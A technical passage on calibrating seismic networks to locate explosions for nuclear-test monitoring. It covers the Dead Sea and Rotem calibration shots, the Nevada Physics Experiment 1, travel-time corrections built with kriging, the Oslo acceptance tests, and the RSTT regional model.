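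The team ended up timing each of the three shots differently. For the first, a small seismic sensor on the charge recorded the moment of detonation. On the second, this sensor came loose from the recording system, so the team calculated the detonation time from when the shock wave reached underwater sensors. For the third, they recorded when the electric fuses fired at the surface and added 10 milliseconds for the detonation to travel down 70 to 75 m of cord at about 7 km/s.

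The second shot also failed to go off when the team first tried to fire it on 9 November. The next day they lowered two more units of TNT beside the charge and fired it successfully. If they had had only one timing method and no spare explosive, they might have lost the shot or its origin time.

A satellite positioning system gave the location at the surface to within a few metres, but winds and strong currents could move the submerged charge around its anchor. Video of the 2,060 kg shot shows yellow gas from the explosion surfacing to one side. Gitterman and Shapira therefore estimated that the position was accurate to about 50 m. They could check the depth more closely from the shock wave's echo off the surface, which gave 73.5 m for the largest charge.

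Livermore's account gives the position to within 20 m and the time to within 20 milliseconds, while the Israeli team gives 50 m and 5 milliseconds. The Israeli figures are the better choice because the team explains how it obtained them. The difference hardly matters for travel times, because a regional wave at 8 km/s covers 50 m in about 6 milliseconds, and an analyst's reading is uncertain by 100 milliseconds or more.

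The published magnitudes differ much more. Sources include the Israeli figures, Livermore's first account, and a later analysis by Livermore seismologists Rodgers, Myers and colleagues, *Analysis of the November 1999 Dead Sea Calibration Shots*.

| Source | 500 kg | 2,060 kg | 5,000 kg | Type of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitterman and Shapira | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | local |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | approximate, "Richter scale" |
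| Rodgers and colleagues | 2.95 | 3.45 | 3.6 | body-wave, estimated from one station |

Gitterman and Shapira also give a body-wave magnitude of 4.1 for the largest shot, half a unit above the estimate by Rodgers and colleagues. In the Dead Sea, half a unit corresponded to roughly a fourfold difference in charge. Researchers who use the shots to relate magnitude to charge size should therefore state which set of magnitudes they used.

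The accounts also differ on the origin time of the second shot. The Israeli team timed it at 13:59:58.21, but the table in Rodgers and colleagues gives 13:59:52.21. Recordings from Mount Meron in northern Israel show that the Israeli time is correct. With the Israeli times, the P waves from the three shots arrived there 0.31, 0.29 and 0.31 seconds earlier than the standard IASPEI-91 table predicts. With the other time, the second shot's P wave would have been 5.7 seconds late. Rodgers and colleagues found that the two larger shots had very similar travel times, so the mistake is probably only in their printed table. Anyone who copied the origin time from that table would have added 6 seconds to every travel time for that shot.

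### Setting out extra recorders

A shot is more useful if instruments record it at many distances and in many directions. More than 30 stations of Israel's national network recorded the Dead Sea explosions, along with the country's two IMS stations and a few temporary stations on the shore.

Temporary recorders can also stand in for stations that don't exist yet. When the Israeli team fired the Rotem shot, an IMS array on Mount Meron was still under construction. The team put temporary instruments there and measured travel times to the site before the array opened.

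The largest Dead Sea shot was strong enough to be recorded more than 2,500 km beyond Israel's borders. But Rodgers and colleagues found that individual distant IMS stations had not recorded the shots well, so the experiment was most useful for regional paths. Only stations in Israel and Jordan recorded the Rotem shot clearly. A station in Cyprus, 460 km away, showed only a weak signal after heavy filtering, and the nearest Turkish station, 558 km away, showed no reliable signal.

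### Keeping the explosion safe

The first two Dead Sea shots served largely to show that the underwater explosions posed no danger to people, property or the environment. The team also obtained a report on possible environmental damage, and the Israeli army and police helped with the operation.

At Rotem the quarry's managers were worried about ground shaking. The quarry had never set off such a large blast without delays between the holes. There were buildings about 4 km away and a high quarry wall only about 220 m from the charge. The team estimated the peak speed of the ground, in millimetres per second, with a formula from earlier blasts:

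PGV = 1000 *K* *R*^(−2.21 *R*^(−0.05)), with *R* = *r* / *W*^(1/3),

where *r* is the distance in metres, *W* is the charge in kilograms and *K* depends on the rock. The team used *K* = 8.5. For 25 tonnes, the formula gives about 1.7 mm/s at the buildings and 150 mm/s at the wall. The limits were 5 mm/s for buildings, from a strict German standard, and 400 mm/s for the wall.

Nine days before the main shot, the team tested the formula with a 6.6-tonne blast nearby. Near the wall, the formula predicted 69 mm/s and the instruments measured 75 mm/s. At 3.7 km, near the buildings, the prediction was 1.1 mm/s and the measurement was 0.8 mm/s.

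The main shot matched the predictions to within 10 per cent at four sites. Near the buildings, the ground moved significantly faster than predicted, so a safety margin is still needed even after a successful trial. The motion there stayed well below the limit, and nobody reported damage.

The team also designed the charge to keep its energy in the ground. They first set off 10 to 12 kg of explosive at the bottom of each of 27 boreholes, opening a roughly spherical cavity in each. After inspecting the cavities with a video camera, they filled each with a tonne or more of explosive and packed the hole above it. Two other holes had ordinary long charges with less packing, and rock burst out of the ground there.

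### Sharing the recordings

The Geophysical Institute of Israel announced the Dead Sea shots well in advance, so neighbouring countries could prepare their own stations. It sent its recordings to interested researchers within a few days. Livermore seismologists then helped organise a UNESCO-sponsored workshop where countries could pool their data.

Pooling was especially valuable because the Dead Sea lies on a border. Israel's stations were on one side of the shots and Jordan's on the other, so combining them closed the azimuthal gap that either network would have had alone.

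Rodgers and colleagues estimated the structure of the crust by comparing travel times recorded in Jordan and Saudi Arabia with predictions from 900 simple models. The best-fitting models had a crust 32 km thick, with an average P-wave speed of 6.1 to 6.2 km/s, which is slower than usual. Such a model can improve predictions for events elsewhere in the region as well as near the shot point.

### Using explosions that others have paid for

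Mines and quarries already set off large charges for their own work. If a mine shares its plans, an agency only has to survey the site and place a sensor and an accurate clock beside the charge. The blast then has an exact origin time, unlike a blast found only in satellite images.

The delays between holes can cause errors in travel times measured at distant stations. Suppose a quarry fires 20 tonnes in 40 holes, one every 25 milliseconds. The blast lasts about a second, and the first hole contains only half a tonne. A nearby station records the wave from the first hole, but at a distant station this wave may be lost in the noise. An analyst may then mark a later wave, and the travel time will seem up to a second too long. An agency can avoid this by paying the quarry to fire all the holes at once, as at Rotem.

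Old explosions are another inexpensive source of ground-truth data. Sokolova, Aristova and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical explosions of the Soviet period on the territory of Kazakhstan*, searched archives and publications for details of Soviet blasts. The blasts include a 1,000-tonne test explosion at Arys in 1957, two double blasts for a mudflow dam at Medeo, near Almaty (about 5,300 tonnes in 1966 and 5,900 tonnes in 1967), a 251-tonne explosion near Almaty in 1981, and two 9-tonne explosions in central Kazakhstan in 1987. Sokolova and colleagues used the records to work out how travel time increases with distance in the region.

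Nobody could repeat the Medeo blasts today just to calibrate a network, so calibration relies on recordings from the stations of the time. These recordings calibrate a modern station directly only if it stands at or near an old one, and the accuracy of the old clocks limits the result. Many other explosions remain unusable because too little is known about them. The Soviet Union fired 175 chemical explosions at Semipalatinsk for military and scientific purposes, and researchers know the details of only about 30.

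Newer shots at Semipalatinsk have better records. The 25-tonne Balapan explosion was fired at a depth of 30 m in a single borehole, and stations up to about 800 km away recorded it. Gitterman and colleagues date it to 17 September 1997, but the data report they cite covers explosions in August and September 1998, so the correct year is probably 1998. Anyone using the shot should check the date in the original report.

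### Physics Experiment 1 in Nevada

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is conducting Physics Experiment 1, a series of explosions with a different purpose. It tests models of how the explosion itself shakes the surrounding rock, produces electromagnetic signals and drives gas through the ground. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024) describe the plan in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*.

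The series has three explosions in P Tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons. Each uses 13,580 kg of Composition B, a mixture of the explosives RDX and TNT. Only the space around the charge changes. In shot A, sand filled the gap between the charge and the rock, so most of the shock passed into the rock. Engineers call such an explosion coupled. Shots B and DL are planned for half-dome chambers with radii of 11 m and 3.8 m. An explosion in a large chamber puts less pressure on the rock and sends out weaker seismic waves. A state could use this effect, called decoupling, to hide a nuclear test.

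Shot A took place on 18 October 2023. *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (Chojnicki, St Clair and colleagues, 2025) reports a yield equivalent to 16.3 tonnes of TNT and a magnitude of 1.7. That magnitude is 1.3 units below Rotem's, although the charges were of similar size. The dry volcanic rock probably absorbed much of the energy, and differences in how the two teams measured magnitude may explain some of the gap. Stations in Nevada recorded the shot out to at least 300 km, but it was far too weak to calibrate a global network.

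Most of the instruments were much closer. *Measurement of Close-in Ground Motion from an Underground Chemical Explosion* reports that 99 per cent of the ground-motion measurements near the source succeeded. Chojnicki and colleagues used a fibre-optic cable as a line of sensors running from 27 m to 1,123 m from the charge. The first wave travelled at about 2,640 m/s out to 420 m and about 2,470 m/s beyond 505 m. The cable also helped them identify which wave each ordinary sensor had recorded. Misidentified waves may be one reason standard formulas perform poorly for small explosions.

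According to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024), the researchers compare these measurements with computer simulations. Junor found in *Electromagnetic signatures of underground chemical explosions* (2025) that the direction of the first electromagnetic signal did not match the predictions of a simple model. Arena reports in *Explosive evidence* (2025) that the scientists are also revising their ideas about how carbon monoxide moves through the rock.

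The team had prepared for the electromagnetic measurements with a separate calibration in 2022. They put a coil in the tunnel, sent out pulses of known strength and measured how the rock weakened and distorted them. This lets them correct the explosion signals for the rock's effect.

For the gas measurements, the team placed tracers at the centre of the charge. *Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport* (Foxe and Morris) lists radioactive xenon-127, tritium, heavy water, iodine, caesium, neodymium, tellurium and uranium. A plug of grout about 21 m long sealed the charge in. The blast shifted the end of the plug by more than 5 cm, but no gas burst out at once. Gas flowed quickly through the rock into the tunnel, where the team sampled it. When they later ventilated the tunnel, sensors 3.5 km away detected the radioactive xenon.

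The next shot in P Tunnel took place almost three years later, on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) announced that it had used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in an experiment focused on decoupling. The announcement doesn't name the shot, but the experiment fits the plan for shot B, which Myers and colleagues expected in 2026. They expected shot DL in 2027.

The announcement compared the experiment to a decoupled nuclear test that the United States accuses China of conducting in June 2020. China has called the accusation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

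NNSA's project team keeps the data from each experiment for two years before releasing them. If the schedule holds, outside researchers will get the data from the latest shot in about September 2028.

### How well a chemical explosion can represent a nuclear test

A chemical explosion is an excellent substitute for a nuclear one when measuring travel times, because waves from both take the same path if they start at the same point. A travel-time correction from one therefore applies to the other.

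A chemical explosion is a poorer substitute when an agency wants to identify a nuclear test or estimate its size. A nuclear device releases its energy from a much smaller volume and at much higher temperatures. It also produces radioactive gases that a chemical charge can't, so the Nevada team had to add tracers. Physics Experiment 1 addresses this problem by using a site with rock similar to that of earlier nuclear tests, so researchers can compare the new signals with the old recordings.

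An explosion in water differs even more from an underground test. Its hot gas forms a bubble that expands and collapses repeatedly, and each pulse sends out more waves. In the largest Dead Sea shot, the pulses were about 0.8 seconds apart. Rodgers and colleagues saw the resulting pattern of strong and weak frequencies in recordings from six Saudi stations. An underground nuclear explosion has no such bubble, so software trained on the Dead Sea recordings might look for the wrong pattern.

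The magnitude of an underwater explosion is also misleading. Livermore puts a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, which has the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, at a magnitude of about 4.0 to 4.5. It gives the largest Dead Sea shot a magnitude of 4.0, although the charge was only 5 tonnes. An agency that ignored the effect of the water would greatly overestimate the charge.

### What a single shot cannot calibrate

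A correction from one shot may not suit events elsewhere. Waves from the Dead Sea reached Mount Meron about 0.3 seconds earlier than predicted, while waves from earthquakes near Izmit in Turkey reached it 2 to 3 seconds late, according to Gitterman and colleagues. Applying the Dead Sea correction to events near Izmit would make the predictions worse.

Some waves may also be missing from the recordings. Rodgers and colleagues could not clearly identify Sn waves from either of the two larger Dead Sea shots. These waves travel poorly in that region, perhaps because some of the mantle rock is partly molten. The shots therefore provided no correction for Sn.

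Reading errors can spoil the corrections even along the paths that a shot covers. Rodgers and colleagues used the residuals from each of the two larger shots to correct the location of the other. This reduced the location error for the 11 November shot from 5.4 to 3.1 km, but increased it for the 10 November shot from 2.2 to 5.4 km.

Rodgers and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent readings of the arrival times at a few stations. The rock can't be the cause, because the two shots were only about 125 m apart. Nobody could have separated these mistakes from the effects of the rock with a single shot, but a second shot at the same place reveals them, because a station whose two residuals differ widely must have at least one bad reading.

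## Deriving travel-time corrections and testing them before use

The residuals from a known event show how early or late waves from that place arrive at each station. A suspected test could happen anywhere, so a monitoring agency also needs this information for places without known events. It combines residuals from many known events with a model of the region's rock to map the time corrections for each station.

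A source-specific station correction, or SSSC, is a map for one station and one type of wave. It gives the number of seconds to add to the standard travel time for an event at each point. Before using the corrections, the agency relocates known events with and without them and compares the results.

### Why one correction per station is not enough

Borovoye, a station in northern Kazakhstan, has digital recordings of more than 700 underground nuclear explosions. *Pn SSSCs for IMS and Surrogate Stations in Asia* (Richards, Burlacu and Fisk, 2002) compares 145 Pn arrival times at the station with those predicted by the IASPEI-91 travel-time table. The average residuals are listed below in seconds, and negative values mean the waves arrived earlier than predicted.

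| Source of the waves | IASPEI-91 alone | With a regional model | With the model and kriging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons tests at Semipalatinsk | +0.51 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| Soviet nuclear explosions for civil purposes | −3.91 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Chinese weapons tests at Lop Nor | −2.52 | +0.85 | +0.02 |
| All 145 arrivals | −1.56 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

The correction has to vary with the source. A single correction for the station would be the overall average, −1.56 seconds, which would make the predictions for Semipalatinsk wrong by 2.07 seconds, four times the original error.

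The regional model helped in all three cases, but it overcorrected for Lop Nor. Waves from there arrived 2.5 seconds earlier than the old predictions and almost a second later than the new ones. Kriging, an interpolation method, removed most of the remaining error. It worked especially well for Lop Nor because the residuals from that site differed from each other by only a few hundredths of a second.

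### From residuals to a map of corrections

Armbruster, Burlacu and colleagues, in *Seismic Location Calibration for Thirty International Monitoring System Stations in Eastern Asia*, describe how they made corrections for the region. For each station and type of wave, the work has three steps:

1. Use IASPEI-91 to compute the residual for each known event at its true location. This residual comes mainly from the rock along the path and from errors in reading the signal.
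2. Divide the region into areas with similar rock and estimate how fast waves travel in each. Then compute the travel time to the station from every point on a grid and subtract the IASPEI-91 time. The difference is the model's correction.
3. Adjust the model's correction near the known events to agree better with their residuals.

The grid points were one degree apart (about 110 km north to south) and extended 20 degrees from each station. The team began with about 25 areas and later used 36. At first they combined the travel-time curves of the areas each path crossed, and later they traced the waves through a three-dimensional model.

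The location software then predicts each arrival as follows:

predicted arrival time = origin time + IASPEI-91 travel time + SSSC,

with small further corrections for the station's height and the Earth's flattened shape.

The third step uses kriging, which estimates a value at one point from a weighted sum of values at others. According to Hipp, in *The NNSA Ground-Based Nuclear Explosion Monitoring Multi-Region Kriging Model*, it differs from other linear methods in two ways. It chooses the weights that make the variance of the expected error as small as possible, and it also estimates that error. For an event at point *x*, the correction is

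*C*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ [*d*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)],

where *m* is the model's correction, *d*ᵢ is the residual from known event *i* at *x*ᵢ, and *w*ᵢ is the weight for that event. The term in brackets is the part of the residual that the model fails to explain.

The weights depend on three quantities. The correlation ρ describes how similar the model's errors are at two source points. It is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The residual variance σ²ᵣ measures the scatter among events at the same place, which comes largely from reading errors. The calibration variance σ²꜀ measures how much the model's error varies from place to place.

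For *n* known events close together, the formulas become simple. The total weight is

*W* = ρ *n* σ²꜀ / (*n* σ²꜀ + σ²ᵣ),

and the corrected prediction has the variance

*V* = σ²ᵣ + σ²꜀ (1 − ρ*W*).

Suppose IASPEI-91 predicts a travel time of 180 seconds and the model's correction is −0.8 seconds. Four known explosions at one site have residuals of −2.3, −1.7, −2.2 and −1.8 seconds, an average of −2.0, so the model leaves −1.2 seconds unexplained. Let σ꜀ be 1 second and σᵣ 0.5 seconds. The next table gives the results for three source points at the same distance from the station, assuming the model's correction is the same for each.

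| Source point | ρ | Correction | Predicted travel time | Standard error (√*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the site of the explosions | 1 | −1.93 s | 178.07 s | 0.56 s |
| Some distance away | 0.5 | −1.36 s | 178.64 s | 1.01 s |
| Far from any known event | 0 | −0.80 s | 179.20 s | 1.12 s |

At the site, the correction is close to the average residual, and most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter between events. Far from the site, only the model's correction remains, and the uncertainty includes both variances. The location software uses this uncertainty as the model error when it calculates the total error assumed for each reading, so readings from well-calibrated paths have more influence on the computed location.

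Hipp describes refinements that the US national laboratories use. Their software allows a different measurement error for each observation and limits how far a known event can affect the map. It also lets the correlation and variances differ between geological regions. The values change gradually across each boundary, because a sudden jump in the corrections could make the location calculation unstable.

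Kriging does not detect errors in residuals, so a wrong label or a misread arrival time for one known event affects the corrections for the whole area around it. An agency should check any residual that differs sharply from others nearby before including it.

### The Oslo acceptance tests

The experts who met in Oslo in January 1999 also recommended tests for proposed corrections. According to NORSAR's report of the meeting, an agency should relocate a set of ground-truth events and check that:

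- the median mislocation falls significantly;
- the mislocation falls by 20 per cent or more for most events;
- the median error ellipse gets smaller, while coverage stays the same or improves;
- the ellipses shrink by 20 per cent or more for most events;
- the travel-time residuals are about the same as before or smaller.

The test events must be held out, meaning they played no part in making the corrections. Enough IMS stations should have recorded most of these events. For older events, other stations may serve as surrogates for IMS stations, but events that rely on surrogates should make up less than half of the set.

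Corrections that pass then go to a testbed, a separate copy of the processing system that receives live data. They must run there for more than a week, and long enough to affect some events and improve their locations. A control board of senior staff makes the final decision. The experts also asked for a full record of changes, so anyone could reproduce both old and new locations.

Checking residuals is the weakest test, because an epicentre can be 8 km off with residuals of zero, as in the earlier two-station example. The live trial mainly tests the software, since few events in any week will have independently known locations. The held-out events provide the strongest evidence about accuracy.

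The experts revised the measures three years later. NORSAR's *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (2002) recommends reporting how many event locations get worse and by how many kilometres, which the 1999 list did not require. It also recommends adjusting the ellipses for the accuracy of the ground-truth locations, because a small ellipse can miss the stated position of a GT5 event but still contain its true position.

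### Smaller ellipses can be misleading

An agency can shrink its error ellipses without improving its locations. If it halves the assumed error of every reading, the relative weights of the readings stay the same, and so do the computed epicentres, but each ellipse becomes half as long and half as wide. A median area of 2,616 square km would fall to 654, below the 1,000 square km target. If the original ellipses had correctly contained 90 per cent of the true locations, the new ones would contain only about 44 per cent, and inspectors who searched within them would miss the true location more than half the time.

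SSSCs create a similar risk because they come with smaller assumed errors. Armbruster and colleagues explain that the ellipses in their tests shrank because the assumed model error was always lower with SSSCs than with IASPEI-91. The smaller area therefore followed from their assumptions, and only the coverage could show whether those assumptions were realistic.

In the 2002 proposal, Richards and colleagues tested their corrections on 156 Soviet nuclear explosions. The median area of the error ellipses shrank from 1,596 square km to 450 with the model and to 196 with kriging. The ellipses contained the true location for 97 per cent of the explosions without corrections, 94 per cent with the model and 100 per cent with kriging.

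The fall in coverage from 97 to 94 per cent with the model's corrections was an improvement, because a 90 per cent ellipse that contains 97 per cent of the true locations is larger than it needs to be. Under a literal reading of the Oslo rule, though, the corrections would be rejected. The kriged ellipses were probably still too large, since all 156 contained the true location. If the ellipses were accurate and the events independent, the chance of that would be less than one in ten million. Many of the explosions shared a test site, so they weren't independent, but the result still suggests that the assumed errors were too large.

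A better rule would be to aim for the smallest ellipses whose coverage is close to the stated 90 per cent.

### The results for East Asia

Richards, Armbruster and colleagues published the project's final results in 2003 in *Seismic Location Calibration for 30 International Monitoring System Stations in Eastern Asia*. By then they had added many earthquakes and also produced corrections for Sn. They relocated 525 known events, almost all GT5 or better, using 5,677 Pn and 1,586 Sn readings from 140 stations.

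| Measure | IASPEI-91 alone | With the model | With the model and kriging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median mislocation | 16.9 km | 11.4 km | 6.5 km |
| Events located more accurately | – | 66% | 85% |
| Mislocation reduced by more than 20% | – | 53% | 78% |
| Events located less accurately | – | 34% | 15% |
| Mislocation increased by more than 20% | – | 27% | 10% |
| Median ellipse area | 2,616 km² | 1,633 km² | 722 km² |
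| Ellipses reduced by more than 20% | – | 95% | 99.6% |
| Coverage of 90% ellipses | 89% | 91% | 92% |

Both sets of corrections pass the Oslo tests for mislocation and ellipses, although the model only narrowly meets the requirement of a 20 per cent improvement for most events. Only the kriged version brings the median ellipse below the target of 1,000 square km, and up to half of its ellipses could still be larger than that. The paper's text gives the model's median area as 1,633 square km, while its summary table gives 1,663, which fits the stated reduction of 953. Both figures are well above the target.

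All three coverage figures are close enough to 90 per cent to be consistent with correct ellipses. With 525 independent events, the measured coverage of a correct 90 per cent ellipse would fall within about 1.3 percentage points of 90 roughly two-thirds of the time. The corrections therefore made the ellipses much smaller without making them misleading, at least for these events.

The stations' average residuals also shrank. For Pn, their typical size fell from 1.89 seconds to 1.33 with the model and 0.22 with kriging. For Sn, it fell from 6.08 seconds to 3.08 with the model and 1.34 with kriging. After kriging, however, the Sn residuals still had a scatter of 3.76 seconds, or about 18 km at the speed of an S wave, so a single Sn reading remains a poor guide to distance.

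The Oslo experts wanted most test events to have enough recordings from IMS stations. But the study used 110 other stations in addition to the 30 IMS stations or their surrogates, with an average of about 14 readings per event. A small explosion might produce only a few readings at IMS stations, so its location error and ellipse could both be much larger than the medians in the table.

In a more direct test, included in the 2002 proposal, the team relocated 18 explosions in China, Kazakhstan, India and Pakistan that a sparse set of IMS stations had recorded, and the improvements were similar. This is encouraging, but 18 events are too few to measure coverage well, and several came from the same test sites. NORSAR's 2002 report advises caution in applying the East Asian results to smaller events.

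The control board of the Center for Monitoring Research, which ran the prototype IDC, accepted corrections for 14 stations in May 2002. The center's staff ran a successful integration test of the final corrections a year later.

### Leave-one-out testing and its weakness

Good ground-truth events are scarce, and an agency that sets many aside for testing has fewer left for making corrections. Richards and colleagues avoided this problem with leave-one-out testing. For each of the 525 events, they recalculated the kriged corrections from the other events and then relocated the one left out, so no event contributed to its own correction.

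The method works well if the events are far apart. But when they are clustered, removing one leaves its neighbours in the data, and their residuals contain nearly the same information. In the numerical example above, the correction at the site is −1.93 seconds, and removing any one of the four explosions changes it by at most about 0.1 seconds. Removing all four changes it to −0.80 seconds. Only removing all four shows what would happen at a new site, because removing one measures accuracy at a site that is still well calibrated.

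Two Soviet explosions from the East Asian study illustrate the difference. Azgir-10, fired in October 1979, had 23 other known events within 4 degrees (about 440 km), while Meridian-2, fired in September 1973, had only one.

| Explosion | Known events nearby | IASPEI-91 alone | With the model | With the model and kriging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azgir-10 | 23 | 19.6 km | 6.8 km | 1.0 km |
| Meridian-2 | 1 | 20.8 km | 8.5 km | 6.6 km |

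The model greatly improved both locations. Kriging reduced the error by a further 5.8 km for Azgir-10 but only 1.9 km for Meridian-2. The study-wide median of 6.5 km covers both well-calibrated places such as Azgir and places with few known events.

An agency investigating a suspected test at an unfamiliar site should therefore expect errors closer to the model's median of 11.4 km. Richards and colleagues likewise expected their corrections to perform about as well as the model alone on average, and substantially better near the Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Semipalatinsk test sites, where they had good calibration data.

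Even the model's results may be somewhat optimistic. Armbruster and colleagues describe assessing the relocations as by far the hardest step because it sent them back to earlier ones, for instance to find more data for areas with poor results. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but each time a team changes its model after seeing the test results, the test events become a little less independent of it.

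An agency can reduce both problems. It can leave out all known events within several hundred kilometres of the one it is testing, and report the results by distance to the nearest remaining event. It can also set some events aside at the start, preferably all those from certain regions, and use them only once, after the corrections are final.

### Why some locations get worse

In the East Asian study, the model made 177 of the 525 locations less accurate, and for 140 of these the error grew by more than 20 per cent. With kriging, 80 became less accurate, 53 of them by more than 20 per cent. Some deterioration is inevitable, since an uncorrected location may be accurate only because errors on different paths happen to cancel. Correcting only some of those errors stops them cancelling.

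Poor station coverage makes large errors more likely. In the tests by Armbruster and colleagues, most of the large errors with SSSCs were for events with fewer than six readings and an azimuthal gap over 200 degrees. These locations were uncertain with or without corrections. Many small events have coverage this poor, so an agency should report their results separately.

A study of a neighbouring region had more mixed results. McLaughlin, Yang and colleagues, in *Seismic Location Calibration in the Mediterranean, North Africa, Middle East*, tested preliminary corrections on 571 events not used directly to build their model. The corrections improved 60 per cent of the locations, by a median of 8 km, and worsened 40 per cent, by a median of 6 km. The overall median mislocation fell only from 16.5 to 14.1 km.

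These corrections fall short of the Oslo tests. Less than a majority of the locations (47 per cent) improved by more than 20 per cent. Coverage dropped from 97 to 91 per cent, but this matters less because 91 is closer to the nominal 90. The median ellipse shrank from 4,600 to 2,240 square km.

McLaughlin and colleagues also used a stricter test. An event passed if its mislocation was below 25 km and its ellipse was under 1,000 square km and contained the known location. The share of events that passed rose from 11 to 24 per cent with the corrections. An agency can't achieve such a rise just by shrinking its ellipses, because an event fails if its ellipse misses the true location. About three-quarters of the events still failed with the corrections, so the network remained far from its target.

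### Fennoscandia, where the corrections went into use first

The prototype IDC began using SSSCs for its reviewed bulletin in April 1999, starting with stations in Fennoscandia (Norway, Sweden, Finland and the adjoining part of Russia). The region was a good place to start because it has old, fairly uniform rock and many stations and mines. In tests on events whose locations were known to within 2 km, the corrections improved location estimates by an average of 9 km. The median area of the error ellipse fell from 3,830 to 1,120 square km, still slightly above the target.

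McLaughlin and colleagues later used Fennoscandian events to check their own three-dimensional model. Its locations were similar to those obtained with the earlier corrections, and its ellipses contained the known location 99 per cent of the time. Coverage this high suggests that the assumed errors were too large for this region.

A later check by Kitov and Koch (2007), *On ground truth events reported in Sweden*, gave a different result. It examined 44 explosions from 2003 to 2005 whose positions the Swedish data centre knew to within 1 km. Six were in the Stockholm archipelago and 38 at the Aitik copper mine in northern Sweden. Locating most of them depended on five IMS stations at regional distances.

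Kitov and Koch relocated the explosions with the SSSCs then in use at the IDC and with the uncorrected IASPEI model. The SSSCs improved the locations near Stockholm but made those at Aitik slightly worse. They also made the ellipses at Aitik too small to contain the mine as often as they should, which the Oslo coverage test was meant to prevent. The uncorrected model's larger ellipses gave consistent results.

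The 38 blasts at Aitik amount to roughly one measurement, and the check doesn't show how well the corrections worked in the rest of Sweden. But an agency can easily keep checking its corrections at a mine like this.

The SSSCs in use before 2004 located the Aitik blasts better than the newer ones did, so an update had made locations there worse. An agency can catch this by keeping a permanent set of test events and relocating them before every change. Kitov and Koch also warn that later regional waves are risky to use because analysts can easily misread or misidentify them. Even a good travel-time correction makes the location worse if the software applies it to the wrong wave.

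### RSTT, one model for the whole network

By 2002, different groups were producing SSSCs for different regions by different methods. Seven of the 14 stations in the Asian proposal already had corrections from another group, while many other stations had none. The IDC had to choose between competing corrections in some areas and rely on the standard table elsewhere.

A partly corrected network can locate events less accurately than an uncorrected one. Suppose an explosion goes off midway between two stations and the waves reach both 2 seconds earlier than predicted. The two errors cancel in the epicentre, and only the origin time is wrong. If the agency corrects the prediction for the western station alone, the eastern wave still seems 2 seconds early, and at 8 km/s the computed epicentre moves 8 km east. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore warned against mixing calibrated and uncalibrated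 readings.

In the late 2000s, the US national laboratories developed a single model for regional waves, called Regional Seismic Travel Time, or RSTT. They adjusted the wave speeds in a three-dimensional model of the crust and upper mantle to fit recorded arrival times. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the software uses an approximation to compute a travel time in about 100 microseconds on a laptop, fast enough for routine use.

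The United States offered RSTT to the treaty organisation in 2012. US scientists and IDC staff then used the model to compute SSSCs for the IMS stations in advance, so the IDC could adopt RSTT without replacing its location software. Before this, only about a third of the network had SSSCs. Each SSSC map covers a single source depth, so the software must use the same correction for shallower and deeper events.

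Bondár, Le Bras and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of NET-VISA association and location performance using Ground Truth events*, tested RSTT as part of a study of NET-VISA, a program for detecting events automatically. They relocated 118 GT5 events from 2013 that had regional readings in the LEB, with and without RSTT. RSTT performed consistently better than the standard table and no worse than the SSSCs in use at the time. The LEB's 90 per cent ellipses contained only 80 per cent of the known locations.

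In the comparison with the older SSSCs, Bondár and colleagues located the events with iLoc, while the LEB locations came from the IDC's software, so some of the difference may come from the programs. A cleaner test would use the same program and readings and change only the travel times.

The IDC began using RSTT corrections in routine operations on 13 August 2020. Saragiotis, Le Bras and Kasmi (2022), in *Integration of RSTT SSSCs in OPS*, compared the REB from the year before the change with that from the year after. They chose shallow events located with at least 20 readings. Distant P waves largely determine the epicentres of such large events, so a poor regional prediction shows up as a large residual. If a small event had mostly regional readings, the software could instead move the epicentre to fit the faulty predictions.

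The residuals generally improved, most of all for Sn. The software could also use more regional readings when computing locations. The percentages below are the shares of Sn readings it used.

| Region | Year before RSTT | Year after RSTT |
|---|---|---|
| World | 45% | 72% |
| North America | 57% | 67% |
| Australia | 11% | 64% |
| Africa | 22% | 72% |

Australia and Africa gained most because they had no SSSCs before. Saragiotis and colleagues report a rise from 45 to 70 per cent for Australia in their conclusions, but these are the same as the worldwide figures, so they are probably a copying error.

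These results are good evidence that RSTT predicts regional travel times better than the previous system did. They don't measure location error, because the comparison used the IDC's own epicentres. The two years also had different events. To complete the test, the IDC would need to relocate events whose locations are known in each region and report their mislocations and coverage.

In a smaller study, *Comparison of KIGAM and IDC REB Analysis Results for Earthquakes*, Park and Saragiotis used RSTT to recalculate the locations of 34 earthquakes around the Korean Peninsula from before the change. The original REB locations tended to lie southwest of those in South Korea's national catalogue. The corrections generally moved them east and north, closer to the catalogue, and 75 per cent of the error ellipses were under 1,000 square km.

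Park and Saragiotis conclude that RSTT improves accuracy in the region. This is plausible because South Korea's dense network should locate inland earthquakes well, but catalogue locations aren't necessarily ground truth. Park and Saragiotis also don't report coverage, meaning how often the error ellipses contain the true location, so the smaller ellipses alone don't show that the uncertainty estimates are right.

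*A data driven, grid refinement approach* (Ranasinghe, Begnaud and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in September 2025, appears to be the most recent published account of RSTT's status at the IDC. It describes RSTT as the model currently used for regional travel times. *Event location in the Geophysical Monitoring System* (McMahon and Harris, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes new location software that the United States is sharing to help the IDC modernise its systems. The software is set up to use the IDC's existing models and corrections, but it can also use more advanced three-dimensional models.

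RSTT is still changing. Earlier versions used a grid spacing of one degree, and Ranasinghe and colleagues have tested spacings from 0.5 down to 0.125 degrees (about 14 km). A finer grid can represent smaller features in the rock, but fewer readings constrain each part of it, so one bad reading can cause a larger error. Their first results indicated that finer grids need stricter data quality control.

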